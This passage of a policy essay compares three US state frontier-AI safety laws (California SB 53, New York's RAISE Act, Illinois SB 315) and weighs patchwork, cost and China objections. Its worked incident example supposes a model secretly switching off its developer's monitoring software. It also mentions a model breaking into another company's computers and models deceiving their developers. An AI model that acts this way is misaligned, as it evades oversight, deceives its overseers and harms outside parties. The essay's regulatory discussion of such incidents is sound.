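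The network first targeted Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, over his work on AI regulation when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. But Bores agreed with part of the patchwork objection. He told Tech Brew, in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone*, that 50 different rules forever would be "not good", and that a federal bill would be the best solution for many AI issues. He thought states should try out rules in the meantime because they can revise them faster. In 2023, he said, New York passed 774 laws and Congress passed 27.

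Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the June 2026 Democratic primary. The result is hard to read as a vote against AI regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher also had $10 million of support from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

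Critics see the spending as an attempt to buy policy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes a very small group of companies, executives and investors using money to shape the rules for their own products. Its total of more than $180 million includes donations from Anthropic, so the criticism applies to both camps. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores had warned the attacks on him would deter other lawmakers. According to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

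The network had less success in November. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The candidate it spent the most to support in a competitive race, Republican Darline Graham, lost the Senate race in South Carolina. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money that crypto and AI super PACs spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

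## Whether state frontier laws conflict, slow innovation or help China

In his 2025 press statements, Billen talked about the people AI was hurting and Congress's failure to protect them, rather than about conflicting rules, lost innovation or China. His side's best answer to the patchwork objection is probably that the three state frontier laws, all of which Encode helped pass, are very similar.

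### How the three laws compare

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 differed a good deal from California's SB 53. Governor Hochul then negotiated a replacement text, which she signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that much of the new wording came from the California law, though New York kept several provisions of its own.

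The rewrite removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The main remaining differences are in deadlines, audits and paperwork, going by the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and a comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

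| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
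| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

New York and Illinois list the same ten topics for the safety plan, in almost the same words. A company has to explain, among other things, how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. New York requires this "in detail", a phrase Illinois doesn't use, so a plan written for New York should satisfy both.

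Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about whether the three state laws amount to a common standard or a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they together set a de facto national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, says the Illinois law "adds to an emerging patchwork".

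The disagreement is partly about what "conflict" means. In the strict sense, two laws conflict if obeying one means breaking the other, and none of the requirements in the table do. The Illinois audit is an extra duty, but neither California nor New York forbids a company from hiring an auditor. The New York and Illinois registration rules duplicate each other. Each state requires a filing that names the company's owners, offices and contacts, and each charges large developers a share of the program's running costs.

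### One incident, three states

Suppose that on Monday, February 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that its newest model has been switching off the company's monitoring software and hiding the fact. The company must report this as a "critical safety incident" because it happened outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York and Illinois give the company 72 hours to report once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. If it has those facts on Monday morning, both reports are due on Thursday morning, February 4. California allows 15 days, until February 16. A company that files in all three states by Thursday morning therefore meets every deadline.

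The company can also use much the same report in each state. New York and Illinois both require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain description. On their reporting forms, they also ask whether the company was using the model internally. Both states accept an amended report if the company learns more later. The main addition in Illinois is that the report must go to the attorney general as well as the emergency management agency. With California's Office of Emergency Services and an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, that makes four recipients. If the incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

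A developer that also operates in New York or Illinois does lose most of the 15 days that California's legislators gave it. This is a small example of Thierer's complaint about large states, except that here California is the state affected. The GW Regulatory Studies Center likewise expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are.

New York and Illinois both require their own reports even if a developer has already reported to another state, but both can accept compliance with federal rules. New York's office may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule if they send the state a copy. Illinois goes further and would treat a company that follows an equivalent federal rule as complying with the state act, but only if that rule also requires outside audits. Congress could therefore remove some of the duplication by passing a law that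 meets these conditions, without preempting state laws.

A company that filed no reports would face up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or up to $3 million in total. The $3 million is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to these penalties in New York and Illinois.

Such reports are also likely to be rare. When a model breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, New York and Illinois require a report only if somebody is hurt, the damage is on a catastrophic scale, or the model also deceived its own developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. These narrow requirements support the argument that the laws impose little burden, but weaken the argument that they improve safety. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California still has to make sure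 the government hears enough about serious incidents.

### Which companies pay, and how much

Encode describes itself as "pro-human pro-AI", and SB 53, the California law it co-sponsored, includes some help for researchers. It set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research, according to a California Legislature (2025) analysis. But the stronger reply to the claim that state frontier laws slow innovation is that they apply to almost no startups.

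The main duties apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The original RAISE Act paired this threshold with a test of more than $100 million in computing costs, which suggests the scale lawmakers had in mind. A developer above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical incidents, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The safety plan, the quarterly summaries of internal risks and the Illinois audit are required only of larger companies.

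The rewrite also addressed much of a16z's worry that the RAISE Act would reach small firms through distillation. The new definitions don't mention distillation, and under New York's final text, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A startup that adapts another company's giant model with modest extra training should fall outside that definition.

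The companies that remain already do much of the work. New York's legislature stated in the act that the major developers already publish safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them give consistent or sufficient information. Mandatory transparency also has support from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules.

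The main change is that a company can no longer quietly drop its promises, because New York or Illinois can fine it if it fails to follow its own safety plan. Companies still make voluntary promises. In October 2026, the White House and some of the leading developers released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step.

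If the laws mostly require what companies already do, as this defense holds, they impose little burden but also do little to improve safety at companies that were already careful. Billen's side can still claim that the laws stop those companies from backsliding and give less careful ones a minimum to meet.

Good figures on cost are scarce. The study a16z cites is about Europe's privacy law, which applies to businesses of every size that handle personal data, so it is very weak evidence of what a law for a handful of AI developers would cost. Oliver Roberts wrote in Bloomberg Government of a "booming $227 million industry in AI governance", but that is the size of a market, not the cost of any state's law. Ramaswamy and Perault propose that companies report their compliance costs anonymously, which suggests that little is known about those costs.

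As a rough upper limit, suppose paperwork, lawyers and auditors cost a large developer $5 million a year, a made-up figure that is probably too high for laws like these. That would be 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and much less for the biggest developers. The expense would be an annoyance, but it seems unlikely to determine whether a company trains its next model.

### The rest of state AI law

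Critics have a better argument about state AI laws other than the frontier laws. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes the patchwork as several separate ones, on subjects such as algorithmic pricing. Its best example is California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature amended in 2025 to make large online platforms label AI-generated content. Newsom then asked for a fix before the law took effect, warning of threats to privacy, but the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

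Chatbot laws are multiplying even faster. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and 14 more states passed similar ones in the first half of 2026, eight of them under full Republican control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). Such laws can apply to small companies, with no 10^26 threshold to exempt them. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) replies that the patchwork complaint "rings hollow" because other consumer industries already cope with differing state rules. That is partly right, but those industries still spend money on compliance, which takes up a larger share of a startup's budget than of a large company's.

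But any burden these laws impose isn't a reason to preempt SB 53, because blocking the three frontier laws wouldn't reduce the number of state rules a chatbot startup faces.

The frontier laws may also become more different over time. The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". New York's new office can consider further reporting requirements without a vote of the legislature. Three sets of officials will decide what counts as "materially increased" risk, so they could interpret even identical wording differently. Ziosi and colleagues list basic matters that California has yet to settle, including how detailed the safety plans should be.

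Encode wants some of this movement. It calls SB 315 "the nation's strongest" AI law and points to the law's audits. The summary of Revanur's interview with Qureshi says approvingly that "the standards keep rising" and that each state win makes the next one easier. State laws can't stay identical while the standard rises state by state, so Encode can't promise companies that today's harmony will last.

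But rising standards are easier to comply with than contradictory ones. If Massachusetts copied the Illinois audit, one audit could serve both states. Different auditors would use different measures, as Frazier and Thierer describe, only if Massachusetts wrote its own audit rules and refused to accept the Illinois report. States could prevent this by recognizing each other's audits and incident reports, which New York and Illinois have not done.

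So far the trend among states is toward agreement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety plans that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Party politics has not been much of an obstacle either. Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with Republican co-sponsors in both chambers, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and Illinois have also accepted the patchwork argument within their own borders. California's SB 53 bars cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

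### How a state law could help China

Billen said little about China in his 2025 statements, and neither side has offered much evidence on whether the frontier laws would delay a leading American developer long enough for a Chinese company to gain on it.

Little in the laws seems likely to cause such a delay. None of the three makes a developer wait for the government to approve a model. The transparency report is due by the day of release, and New York and Illinois accept the "system card", the technical document that developers often publish with a new model anyway. The Illinois audit is yearly and doesn't hold up individual releases. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without a current registration, but registering only requires filling in a form and paying a fee.

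Disclosure could also hurt if a Chinese competitor learned something useful from a safety plan or an incident report. But the laws let developers black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or national security, and New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

In February 2025, Perault of a16z called the release of DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment" and said in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) that the country could not compete under a state-by-state patchwork of laws. DeepSeek shows that a Chinese company could get close to the frontier, which makes any delay in the United States more harmful. But it got there before any American state had a frontier safety law, so its progress can't be evidence that such laws help China.

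*America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a 2026 commentary in Fortune, argues that Chinese companies have one national framework while American founders waste engineering talent on contradictory rules, and that innovation stops when compliance costs more than development. That could happen to a startup with a small budget and customers in many states, but it is very unlikely to happen to a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The commentary also concedes that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation". If China's advantage is having a single set of rules, the American equivalent is a federal frontier law rather than a moratorium.

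The laws don't single out American companies, either. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters, so a large Chinese company that offered its model there would have to file the same reports. But New York would find it harder to collect a fine from a company in Beijing than from one in San Francisco, and a Chinese company could stay out of the state.

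The laws require a developer's safety plan to cover how it protects its unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft. This might help the United States keep its lead, since a Chinese laboratory that stole the weights would gain far more than it could from American companies spending a few days on paperwork. The benefit is uncertain, because the laws make companies describe their security and follow that description but don't set a minimum standard.

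The evidence so far comes from one state and covers a short period. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI made "striking advances" in mathematics, coding and other areas in the year after SB 53 passed. Nobody knows how that year would have gone without the law, and companies have yet to work under the 72-hour deadlines or the Illinois audit. But if SB 53 slowed American developers, the effect was too small to be obvious.
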